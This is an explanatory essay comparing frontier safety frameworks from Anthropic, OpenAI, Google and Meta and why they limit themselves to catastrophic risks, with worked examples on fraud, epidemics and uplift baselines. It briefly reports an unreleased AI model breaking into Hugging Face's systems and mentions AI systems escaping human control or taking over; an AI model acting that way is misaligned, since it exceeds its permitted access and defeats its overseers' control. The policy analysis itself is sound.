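# Why AI developers limit their frontier safety frameworks to catastrophic risks

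## What frontier safety frameworks cover and leave out

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) for dangerous abilities, and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta with its Frontier AI Framework in early 2025.

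Frontier safety frameworks cover three kinds of danger: weapons that could kill on a large scale, attacks that could do enormous economic damage, and AI systems that escape human control. They leave out most of the harms that people already encounter in AI products, such as fraud, biased decisions, harassment and false information. Developers handle those under other rules, mainly usage policies, which limit what customers may do with a model.

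### From threat model to release decision

OpenAI's rules on biological weapons show how the parts of a framework fit together. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to do what harm, and how. At the lower of the framework's two danger levels in biology, OpenAI worries that a capable enough model might help more "novices", people with a basic technical background in the field, build a weapon. Terrorist attacks with known biological agents would then become more likely and more frequent.

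OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the threat model, describing the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do without the model, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A model adds little to that baseline by reciting textbook facts and much more by working out why a beginner's laboratory procedure keeps failing.

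Evaluations are tests that indicate whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI runs them during development and before release, and it tries to draw out everything the model can do, because a test that missed some capabilities would understate the danger. Nobody can responsibly test whether a novice can build a weapon, so the evaluations measure this indirectly. OpenAI gives biological tests priority over chemical ones because it judges that biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the biological results for the whole category.

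If a model reaches High, OpenAI must apply security controls of a set standard while developing it and add safeguards against misuse before anybody outside the company can use it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards the release needs. OpenAI's top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model would reach the next level, "Critical", if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could fully engineer a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI commits to halting further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

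OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 is a recent example. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the company's finding that the model met the High threshold in biology. Outside testers had received access three weeks before the release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes an early variant that ran without its classifiers, the separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. That variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

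Companies differ in how firmly they commit themselves. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to take alone. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and release.

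Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google releases a model externally only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. When it judges misuse risk, it may take into account that another company's model is equally capable and less well protected. A model that reaches none of the framework's thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for further development and release.

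The choice of risks matters because only risks with a threshold can hold up a release under the framework or, at OpenAI's Critical level, the development of a model. Someone has to raise any other harm, however common, through another of the company's procedures.

### The versions in force and their scope

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In the introduction, the company describes the RSP as its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, but adds that "they are not the only risks we consider important". It says it addresses other risks through its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. It also says that it wants to keep the RSP focused on central measures and will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that go further.

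Version 3.1 of Google's framework, dated 17 April 2026, covers "possible severe risks stemming from high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. Google presents it as a complement to a wider set of responsibility and safety practices that address other risks. Google lists the areas where early research suggests that significant or severe risks are most likely to arise, and says it continues to look for more.

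OpenAI's version 2, dated 15 April 2025, is the oldest of the three. OpenAI explains its scope in a footnote on the first page, saying that its safety work as a whole deals with many harms less severe than those the framework covers, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude".

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announces that the company will "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a rewrite already in progress. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI found early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In the same August publication,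 OpenAI reports that it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

Version 2 has stayed in use in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra as the first model the company rates Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the November release, still follows version 2's three main categories. In its August announcement, OpenAI called for a "broader approach", by which it meant applying monitoring, alignment work and security at every stage of training. It did not propose adding fraud, bias or other everyday harms.

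### Three definitions of the worst harms

Each company has its own name for the risks it covers, and the names do not mean quite the same thing.

OpenAI's term is "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. None of the other developers gives figures. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost its victims ten billion dollars would be a serious crime problem in any country, but it would fall far below OpenAI's threshold. The definition excludes no subject by name, so fraud on a large enough scale would count as severe, though severity is only one of the tests that a risk must pass.

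Anthropic does not put a number on "catastrophic risk". In a footnote, it defines the term as the worst harms that advanced AI could do, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate compliance documents. Read literally, this is a higher threshold than OpenAI's. A chemical attack that killed three thousand people would count as severe harm for OpenAI, but it would not threaten humanity's existence and might not destabilise any global system.

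Anthropic's individual thresholds are slightly more specific. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the company has in mind events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. For known types of weapons, it requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and doesn't specify how many deaths would count as catastrophic.

Google's framework uses "severe" throughout without defining it. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point where a model could cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. The framework's glossary has no separate entry for either word, so an outsider cannot tell how much lower the new tier is. The tier applies only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to AI systems that might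 undermine human control, so it adds smaller cases of dangers the framework already covered but no new kinds of harm.

These differences affect how far outsiders can check a company's choices. They can compare a proposed risk with OpenAI's numbers and dispute the estimate, but with Anthropic and Google they first have to argue about what the wording means.

### Which risks each company covers

The table lists the areas for which each framework has a capability threshold. For OpenAI, it lists Tracked Categories and Research Categories. OpenAI tests Tracked Categories at every release its framework covers. It studies Research Categories because they could contribute to severe harm, although they do not yet meet its conditions for tracking.

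| Risk area | Anthropic (RSP 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds: known weapons, novel weapons | Tracked Category | Critical level, plus a lower tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research Category | Same levels as biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Tracked Category | Critical level |
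| Harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour | No threshold | No category | Critical level, marked "exploratory" |
| AI that speeds up or automates AI research | Threshold | Tracked Category | Two critical levels |
| AI systems that act against their developers' intentions | Threshold | Several Research Categories | Tracked level |
| Fraud, bias, harassment, everyday misinformation | No threshold | No category | No level |

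Anthropic's RSP has no threshold for cyberattack, which may surprise readers given how much attention AI-assisted hacking received in 2026. Its four thresholds cover known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. None of them requires a particular safeguard at any level of hacking skill. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover those four threats "at a minimum", so the company can also assess cyberattack in a report if it chooses.

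Anthropic has likewise dropped nuclear weapons from its list. According to its change log, its 2025 thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, while the current ones name only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI continues to study nuclear and radiological threats and notes that any response would involve the US government, partly because the relevant information is classified.

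The companies differ most on manipulation. Google has a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, though it calls the research "nascent" and says the threshold could change substantially. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. But the contents of its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* list harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said that document describes how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI may therefore address a risk even if the Preparedness Framework leaves it out.

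All three companies cover biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research, and all three pay some attention to AI systems that resist human control. None covers the harms in the bottom row. They differ on many of the risks in between, including cyberattack and nuclear weapons, which most people would call catastrophic. A general preference for catastrophic risks can explain why bias and harassment are missing, but it can't by itself explain why one company has a threshold for cyberattack and another has none.

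### How the limit arose

Frontier safety frameworks have had this limit from the start. Anthropic's first RSP, of 19 September 2023, covered catastrophic risks and left misinformation, bias and toxic output to other work at the company. Anthropic has since issued eight further versions, including a complete rewrite in February 2026. It has changed the thresholds, the safety levels and how firmly it commits itself, but it still handles those other harms outside the RSP.

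OpenAI took the same approach a few weeks later. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, it said its coming framework was meant to protect against catastrophic outcomes and would "complement and extend" its existing work on risk. OpenAI (2023) published the first version, labelled "Beta", on 18 December. It defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or lead to the severe harm or death of many people, and it included existential risk. The 2025 version replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm" and "many" people with "thousands", but kept the same dollar figure.

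In 2026, OpenAI said it had created the framework as a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning how to respond to new capabilities. When it created the framework, its models were well short of the levels it had described. This origin partly explains why a framework differs from a usage policy. The staff who enforce a usage policy can learn from the abuse they see each day, whereas developers writing a framework have to prepare for events that have not happened. OpenAI similarly notes in version 2 that new risks of severe harm may need significant safeguards before anyone has suffered from them.

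The companies did not arrive at similar limits independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the limit than if each had weighed the whole range of AI harms and settled on the same few. In notes on its October 2024 revision, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped from the start to offer an example that others might draw on. OpenAI acknowledges that part of its reporting procedure parallels Anthropic's, and Google cites both companies' documents as part of the discussion that informed its own.

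### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is the only one of the three to publish a general test for what belongs on its main list. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates is:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the level of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.
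4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once when it occurs, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI notes that Meta's framework partly informed these criteria. A risk has to meet all five, which makes the list much more selective than the definition of severe harm alone. For example, AI-written propaganda might gradually reduce trust in elections over a decade and eventually do immense damage. The risk could still fail the criteria because nobody knew how to measure a model's contribution, because propagandists could already do much the same with older tools, or because society had time to notice and respond. Each of these reasons corresponds to an argument for the narrow scope, and each is open to dispute.

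OpenAI's five criteria leave room for judgement, and reasonable people could apply them to the same danger and disagree. OpenAI describes its process as a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and on advice from outside experts, industry bodies and governments. Anthropic and Google say less about how they choose which risks to cover. Anthropic refers to the catastrophic risks that it prioritises most and requires each Risk Report to state the criteria used to choose the threats it assesses. Google points to early research on where severe risks are likely to appear.

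### Telling a company's reasons from other people's

Arguments for the narrow scope come from several sources, and a company may not have given all of them itself. Anthropic's rewrite of its RSP in February 2026 shows the difference, although the dispute there was about how strong the commitments should be, not which risks they should cover. In the policy, Anthropic justifies the change by a collective action problem: if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, defends the change on balance, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. Only the first of these arguments is Anthropic's own justification in the policy.

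The reasons a developer states in its framework carry the most authority. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The wording is therefore the company's considered position, and outsiders can hold the company to it. The framework is also public, and lawyers, regulators and competitors will read it, so it may omit motives such as cost or commercial pressure.

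Employees who write or speak in their own name are often franker and more detailed, and those who helped draft a framework may know why a particular risk was dropped. However, they cannot commit their employer, and colleagues may remember the decision differently. A company's statements outside its framework, like OpenAI's post of August 2026, carry the company's authority, but the framework's terms change only when the company publishes a new version.

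Outside researchers and commentators sometimes give better arguments for limiting a framework to catastrophic risks than the company that wrote it has given. These arguments deserve to be considered on their merits, since the narrow scope could be wise even if the developers adopted it for poor reasons. But they are very weak evidence of what the developers were thinking, unless the company or its staff have said something similar.

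## Severity and irreversibility as the reason

Developers come closest to explaining the narrow scope of their frameworks when they discuss how severe a harm could be and whether it could be reversed. After release, a company can find and correct most of the harms its products cause. A few harms, however, would be complete or unstoppable by the time anyone noticed them. For those, the company has to decide on safeguards before release, without a past incident to guide it, and it needs a procedure that can keep a model from being released.

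### How developers make the argument

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have published the fullest version of this argument, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They begin with ordinary risks, for which they recommend a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". A company releases a new technology in stages to a growing number of users, watches for trouble through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), and then adds stricter safeguards against the problems that have occurred. They would include some precautions from the start, but they warn that measures adopted too early often backfire because the effects of a new technology are hard to forecast.

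Shah and colleagues limit their paper to severe risks from AI, meaning risks of incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", though they add that other risks are also important. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by calculation, because a test that ignited the atmosphere would have killed everyone. Shah and colleagues argue that severe risks from AI need the same kind of precaution, because "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild".

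Strictly, this explains the scope of a research paper, not of Google's framework, but the two are closely connected. According to the paper, Google puts its strategy against misuse into practice through the framework, and two of the paper's authors, Four Flynn and Anca Dragan, helped announce the framework's September 2025 revision. That announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), says Google designed the framework to "address risks in proportion to their severity".

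OpenAI makes parts of this argument in separate statements. Of its five criteria for Tracked Categories, "instantaneous or irremediable" is the most relevant here. People have no time to act between the warning and the damage if a harm is felt at once, and more time does not help if there is no feasible remedy. A risk needs only one of these features to meet the criterion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, presents the five criteria as identifying the capabilities that it is a priority for OpenAI "to prepare in advance" for. OpenAI also makes part of the argument when it says that new risks may need safeguards before anyone has suffered from them.

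Neither company explains in detail why preparation needs a separate procedure with the power to block a release, but the reason can be inferred. Staff who correct product harms can point to complaints and victims, but someone who wants to delay a launch because of an epidemic that has never happened has only a threat model and some test results. Meanwhile, everyone in the company can see the drawbacks of a delay. Under a rule adopted in advance, those test results can be enough to stop a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, before the public had access to the model, while it strengthened and tested protections.

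OpenAI has since applied the same logic to earlier stages of a model's development. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so safeguards added at release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. The company says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

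### What correction saves in two invented cases

Suppose a new model lets criminals run a telephone fraud using cloned voices of victims' relatives, and the fraud costs victims $20 million a week. The company discovers the method and blocks it after six weeks, when victims have lost $120 million. Over a full year they would have lost $1.04 billion, so blocking the method prevented $920 million of losses, or 88 per cent.

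Suppose also that the same release has a one in 1,000 chance of giving some group the help it needs to start an epidemic that would kill 200,000 people. The group gets its answers in the third week after the model comes out and releases the pathogen in the tenth. Ten people catch it, and the number infected doubles every week. Doctors recognise the outbreak eight weeks later, when 2,560 people have been infected. The company blocks the model the same day, but a week later the number has reached 5,120. The block may stop a second group, but it saves nobody from this epidemic, because the pathogen no longer depends on the model. Quarantine and vaccines might still reduce the death toll, but the company cannot provide those by changing its product.

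A pre-release safeguard that stops nine out of ten attempts at either kind of misuse would cut weekly fraud losses to $2 million and the chance of the epidemic to one in 10,000. Expected deaths in the table are the deaths in the epidemic multiplied by its probability.

| Company's response | Fraud losses in the first year | Expected deaths from the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.04 billion | 200 |
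| Blocks the misuse on discovery | $120 million | 200 |
| Adds the safeguard before release, then blocks on discovery | $12 million | 20 |

If the safeguard costs $300 million in delays and refused requests, it is a poor investment against the fraud alone, because it saves only an extra $108 million. But it also prevents 180 expected deaths from the epidemic at about $1.7 million each, which rich countries already pay to prevent road deaths. A company that treated both dangers the same way would either spend too much on the fraud or act too late to prevent the epidemic.

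The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the chance of the epidemic were one in a million, the same safeguard would cost about $1.7 billion for each expected death prevented, and few governments would pay that. If the company took a year to notice the fraud, correction would prevent none of the first year's losses.

Whether a company can correct a harm also depends partly on how it releases the model. The example assumes that customers reach the model through the company's own servers, where the company can change it. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and run it without permission. The company then couldn't block either the fraud or the epidemic. A harm that it could safely wait to correct on its own servers might therefore need safeguards in advance if it published the weights.

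### The cost of acting early

Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a company that acts on a risk before the evidence is clear may take measures that prove disproportionate, unnecessary or even counterproductive. They respond by preparing for risks that could arise from foreseeable advances in AI and leaving more speculative risks to later research.

The measures have substantial drawbacks even when they are justified. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitored. In September, it wrote that it expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defence against cyberattacks. Few products would remain viable if developers applied such measures to every imaginable harm, which is a good reason to keep the heaviest measures for a short list of risks.

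It is harder to say how short the list should be. Shah and colleagues cite airline deregulation as an example of removing rules that cost more than they were worth, since it brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But the United States deregulated fares and routes, and kept its rules on aircraft safety. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI report one of these rules in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Under an American standard from 1988, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people, well below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition, yet aviation regulators demand strong safeguards before a plane carries any passengers.

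Irreversibility explains why some safeguards have to come first, but not why the threshold should be thousands of deaths rather than hundreds or dozens. Shah and colleagues deliberately don't set a threshold, writing that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. But a company writing a framework needs a threshold to know which models to hold back, and OpenAI chose its own figures.

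### Harms that the victim cannot undo

Many harms far below any framework's threshold are irreversible for the victim. If a teenager uses an AI tool to make a fake sexual image of a classmate, copies may circulate for years after the company blocks such requests. A company can also correct a chatbot that gave wrong advice about a drug dose, but it cannot reverse the death of a patient who followed that advice.

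A defender of the narrow scope can answer that the company can still protect later victims of the fraud. The early victims may never recover their savings, but the block spares everyone whom the criminals would have called from the seventh week on. In the epidemic, the later victims are already in danger when the company learns of the first. On this view, a harm is irreversible in the relevant sense if it is discovered too late to protect most of the people it will affect. Shah and colleagues define severe harm in a similar way. They exclude any harm that happens regularly, such as self-driving car crashes, even though a fatal crash cannot be undone.

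That answer is coherent, but accepting it means accepting that some people will suffer serious harm so that a company can learn from it. This is easier to defend when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Companies can foresee some harms before anyone is hurt, such as people using an image generator to humiliate someone they know.

Developers don't always wait for someone to be irreversibly harmed before adding safeguards. According to Flynn and colleagues, Google applies safety measures as part of its standard development work and before a model reaches a critical threshold. Since safeguards before release also exist outside the frameworks, needing them isn't enough to place a risk in one. The risk must also warrant the framework's testing, senior review and power to stop a launch. Irreversible harm to individuals is a strong reason for safeguards in advance, but a weaker reason to put each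 such risk through the same process as biological weapons.

### Harms that build up slowly

Severe harm may also arrive gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include many that the frameworks leave to other rules, such as misinformation, theft of personal data, discrimination and intrusive surveillance.

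Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to connected parts, just as the failure of a single power station can overload the rest of an electrical grid. Feedback makes the disturbance larger. For example, a government might respond to unrest with more surveillance, which provokes more resistance and then more surveillance, until its democratic institutions weaken. Once a system passes a critical threshold, even a small shock can change all of it.

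The paper illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices are attacking power grids. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

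This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves the probabilities and the location of the critical thresholds to other work. It shows that accumulated harms could lead to catastrophe, so severe and irreversible harm need not be sudden. It does not show that this route is as likely as an engineered epidemic, or that ordinary AI harms are adding up in this way.

OpenAI's wording allows for harms that build up slowly. A society that had passed one of Kasirzadeh's thresholds would have suffered an "irremediable" harm, however long it took to get there. OpenAI already tracks the risk from AI that improves itself, which need not take the form of a single event. It describes this risk as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" in capabilities and as "potentially irremediable". To exclude a slow social harm, OpenAI needs another criterion, such as whether anyone can measure the model's contribution.

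Defenders of the frameworks reasonably reply that slow harms leave time for other institutions to act. Legislators can pass laws, courts can award damages and banks can change how they check a caller's identity. Shah and colleagues similarly exclude from their paper what they call structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems when no single one is at fault. They reason that each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create alone.

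Blocking a release is also poorly suited to this kind of harm. If the products of ten companies each reduce public trust a little over ten years, no single model does enough harm to reach a threshold, and holding one back would change almost nothing.

But the reply depends on somebody noticing the harm in time. A bank sees only its own fraud cases and a school only its own fake images, so each may deal competently with what it sees while nobody adds up the total. Time also helps little when the harm damages the institutions that are supposed to respond. A parliament can regulate misleading political content only if enough voters and legislators can still agree on what is happening, and a court that cannot tell authentic recordings from fake ones will struggle to compensate people injured by the fakes.

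The reply also fails when reversal becomes too difficult. A company that has dismissed its staff can't quickly stop using the AI system that replaced them, even after learning of the system's faults. Gradual harms can also develop quickly compared with the pace of legislation. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical on 1 September, about seven months later. Few legislatures could draft, debate and bring into force a major law in that time.

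In any of these conditions, a developer can't assume that others will deal with a harm just because it develops over years. Someone has to watch the trend, and developers have records of how people use their models that outside institutions lack. A release threshold isn't necessarily the right instrument for these harms.

### More attention, or a place of their own

Even if developers should give severe, irreversible harms more attention than any others, it does not follow that only those harms belong in the framework.

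In its footnote on scope, OpenAI asks for attention to the worst risks "commensurate with their magnitude". By that standard, smaller risks would get less attention. The footnote reasonably explains how the company divides its effort, but not why the framework could not include a lower tier with lighter tests that could not stop a release.

Google's framework has a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, which Flynn and colleagues say will help the company find and evaluate "potential less extreme risks sooner". The tier covers no new kinds of harm, but it shows that a company can act in proportion to severity by grading risks as well as by excluding the less severe ones.

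Safety engineers have long graded risks by severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that engineers in safety-critical industries count any potential source of harm as a hazard. They then assess its risk, often by setting a "safety integrity level" that determines how much protection the system needs. A small hazard gets a low level but stays on the list. The paper asks whether an AI system with a wrongly specified goal becomes hazardous only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who would decide that. It is about safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe), not directly about the scope of company frameworks, but its question applies to both. It also recognises that some researchers leave out lesser harms to keep the analysis focused.

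Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In the invented example, the epidemic accounts for 200 expected deaths. A fault in medical advice that was certain to kill 400 people would account for twice as many, although it would fall far below OpenAI's threshold. The company might still be right to put the epidemic first, but the reason would be that it could correct the advice once it noticed the deaths. If it compared only expected deaths, it would put the medical fault first.

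Industries that could cause a catastrophe also set limits on much smaller harms. An accident at a nuclear plant could contaminate a region, but British regulators also limit the danger to a single person. Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

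The severity and irreversibility of catastrophic risks are reasons to give them more attention, but a developer needs a further premise to justify limiting its framework to them. That premise might be that adding lesser harms would draw time and authority away from the worst ones, or that the company's other procedures already deal with lesser harms well enough. The developer would have to support either claim with evidence from its own organisation.

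## Novelty compared with existing tools and existing law

A developer might leave a harm out of its framework because people could already cause it without advanced AI, or because the law already deals with it. Both are claims that the harm is not new, and people often conflate them, but they depend on different facts. Checking the first requires comparing what people can do with and without a model, while checking the second requires looking at statutes, courts and regulators.

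Whether existing tools already make a harm possible and whether existing law already prohibits it are separate questions. If a model enabled a beginner to make a biological weapon, the beginner's ability would be new, but making the weapon would already be a crime. People spread false rumours about public events long before AI existed, and in many countries it is legal to do so.

### The net-new criterion

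*Frontier AI Framework* version 1.1 (Meta, 2025) compares AI with older tools. Its "net new" criterion takes into account the scale of an outcome, the actor and the cost.

OpenAI adopted the criterion about ten weeks later in nearly the same words and added its 2021 baseline.

The reference to actors and costs matters because a biological attack is not new in itself. Governments built biological weapons long before language models existed, but an attack by four people with one year of laboratory training and a small budget might be new.

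This comparison makes sense because a developer can only prevent the harm that its own model adds. If a model refuses to explain how a common lock works, it inconveniences locksmiths without stopping burglars, who can find the same information in any library. Meta says its approach avoids "over-ascribing risk" to a model just because it has a particular ability, and avoids holding back models that pose no catastrophic risk.

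### Uplift and the choice of baseline

The "net new" test applies to kinds of risk. To judge a particular model, developers use a related measure, counterfactual uplift, which is the difference the model makes over other available tools. If 38 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory task with the model and 5 of 100 complete it without the model, the uplift is 33 percentage points. Meta describes "uplift studies" as experiments of this type, in which a control group has only existing resources.

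The result depends on what counts as an existing resource. Under Meta's 2025 definition, the control group could use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Suppose that 5 beginners in 100 succeed with the tools of 2021, and that four successive models raise the number to 12, 20, 29 and 38. Each model adds at most nine points over the one before, so a company might reasonably judge each one safe to release, even though the fourth adds 33 points over the tools of 2021.

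A fixed baseline prevents the danger from creeping up in this way. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for its biological threshold and a 2024 baseline for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High level for AI research if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have, compared with what they had in 2024. Meta also changed its wording when it replaced its 2025 document with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, under which an outcome is net new if people could not bring it about "without access to general-purpose AI".

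Fixed baselines become less realistic as they age. Once other companies have released capable models, an attacker can get much of the same help elsewhere, and one company's refusal may protect nobody. OpenAI addresses this by allowing itself to adjust its safeguard requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The capability remains a Tracked Category throughout.

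Meta's 2025 framework had a stricter comparison for its most serious threshold. Meta would stop development if it could not reduce the risk from a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Two equally capable models from rival companies might both fall below this threshold, since an attacker could use either. Meta would still have withheld a model that gave significant uplift. It has since extended the threshold to models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

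### Voice-cloning fraud under the criterion

Telephone fraud with cloned voices seems like a harm that the net-new criterion should exclude, because swindlers have impersonated people for as long as there have been telephones, and software that imitated a particular voice already existed in 2021.

Suppose, though, that a human caller costs a criminal group $30 a day and makes 60 calls, or 50 cents a call. An AI system that imitates a relative's voice and conducts the conversation costs 5 cents a call. If one call in 5,000 succeeds in either case and the victim loses $2,000, the group takes in an average of 40 cents a call. The AI therefore makes the scam profitable, turning an average loss of 10 cents a call into a profit of 35 cents.

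Whether the fraud is net new depends on how one describes it:

| Outcome | Possible with the tools of 2021? | Net new? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal imitates a relative by telephone and obtains money | Yes | No |
| A large criminal organisation makes 100,000 such calls a day | Yes, with about 1,700 callers | No |
| Five people make 100,000 such calls a day | No | Yes, because of the actor |
| A group makes 100,000 such calls a day for $5,000 | No, human callers would cost $50,000 | Yes, because of the cost |
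| Criminals make 10 million such calls a day | No, they would need about 167,000 callers | Yes, because of the scale |

It is fair for the last three descriptions to specify exactly what AI changes, because biological weapons count as net new only when described in the same detail. Governments could already carry out a biological attack, so it would fail the test if the description left out the actor and the cost. A developer that counts these details for weapons has to count them for fraud as well.

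The novelty criterion therefore excludes much less than its name suggests. AI reduces the cost of almost any task that involves language or software, including most crimes of that kind. The criterion still rules out some weak arguments, such as the claim that a model is dangerous because it can repeat well-known facts, but it does not exclude fraud, harassment or propaganda on a scale that people could not previously afford.

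Under OpenAI's rules, the severity criterion is the more likely obstacle. OpenAI has not published an assessment of voice-cloning fraud against its five criteria. At 10 million calls a day, victims in the example would lose $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. That is less than 1 per cent of $200 billion, the least that OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" can mean. The other criteria are easier to meet, because the causal path is obvious, OpenAI could test a model in simulated calls, and victims lose the money immediately.

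Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes supports this reading. Meta said in 2025 that it sought to consider risks that met all four of its criteria. One criterion was that the risk be net new, but none required it to be measurable. The list included "widespread economic damage" from large-scale fraud and scams. Its example was "pig butchering", in which a swindler gains a victim's trust over weeks or months before taking the money. The threat scenario was a scam that AI runs from start to finish for much less than such services cost on the black market.

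Meta kept large-scale fraud in the later version and named impersonation as one of the methods. It describes a hypothetical system that runs tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts and launders the proceeds with little human help. Such an operation could easily use voice cloning.

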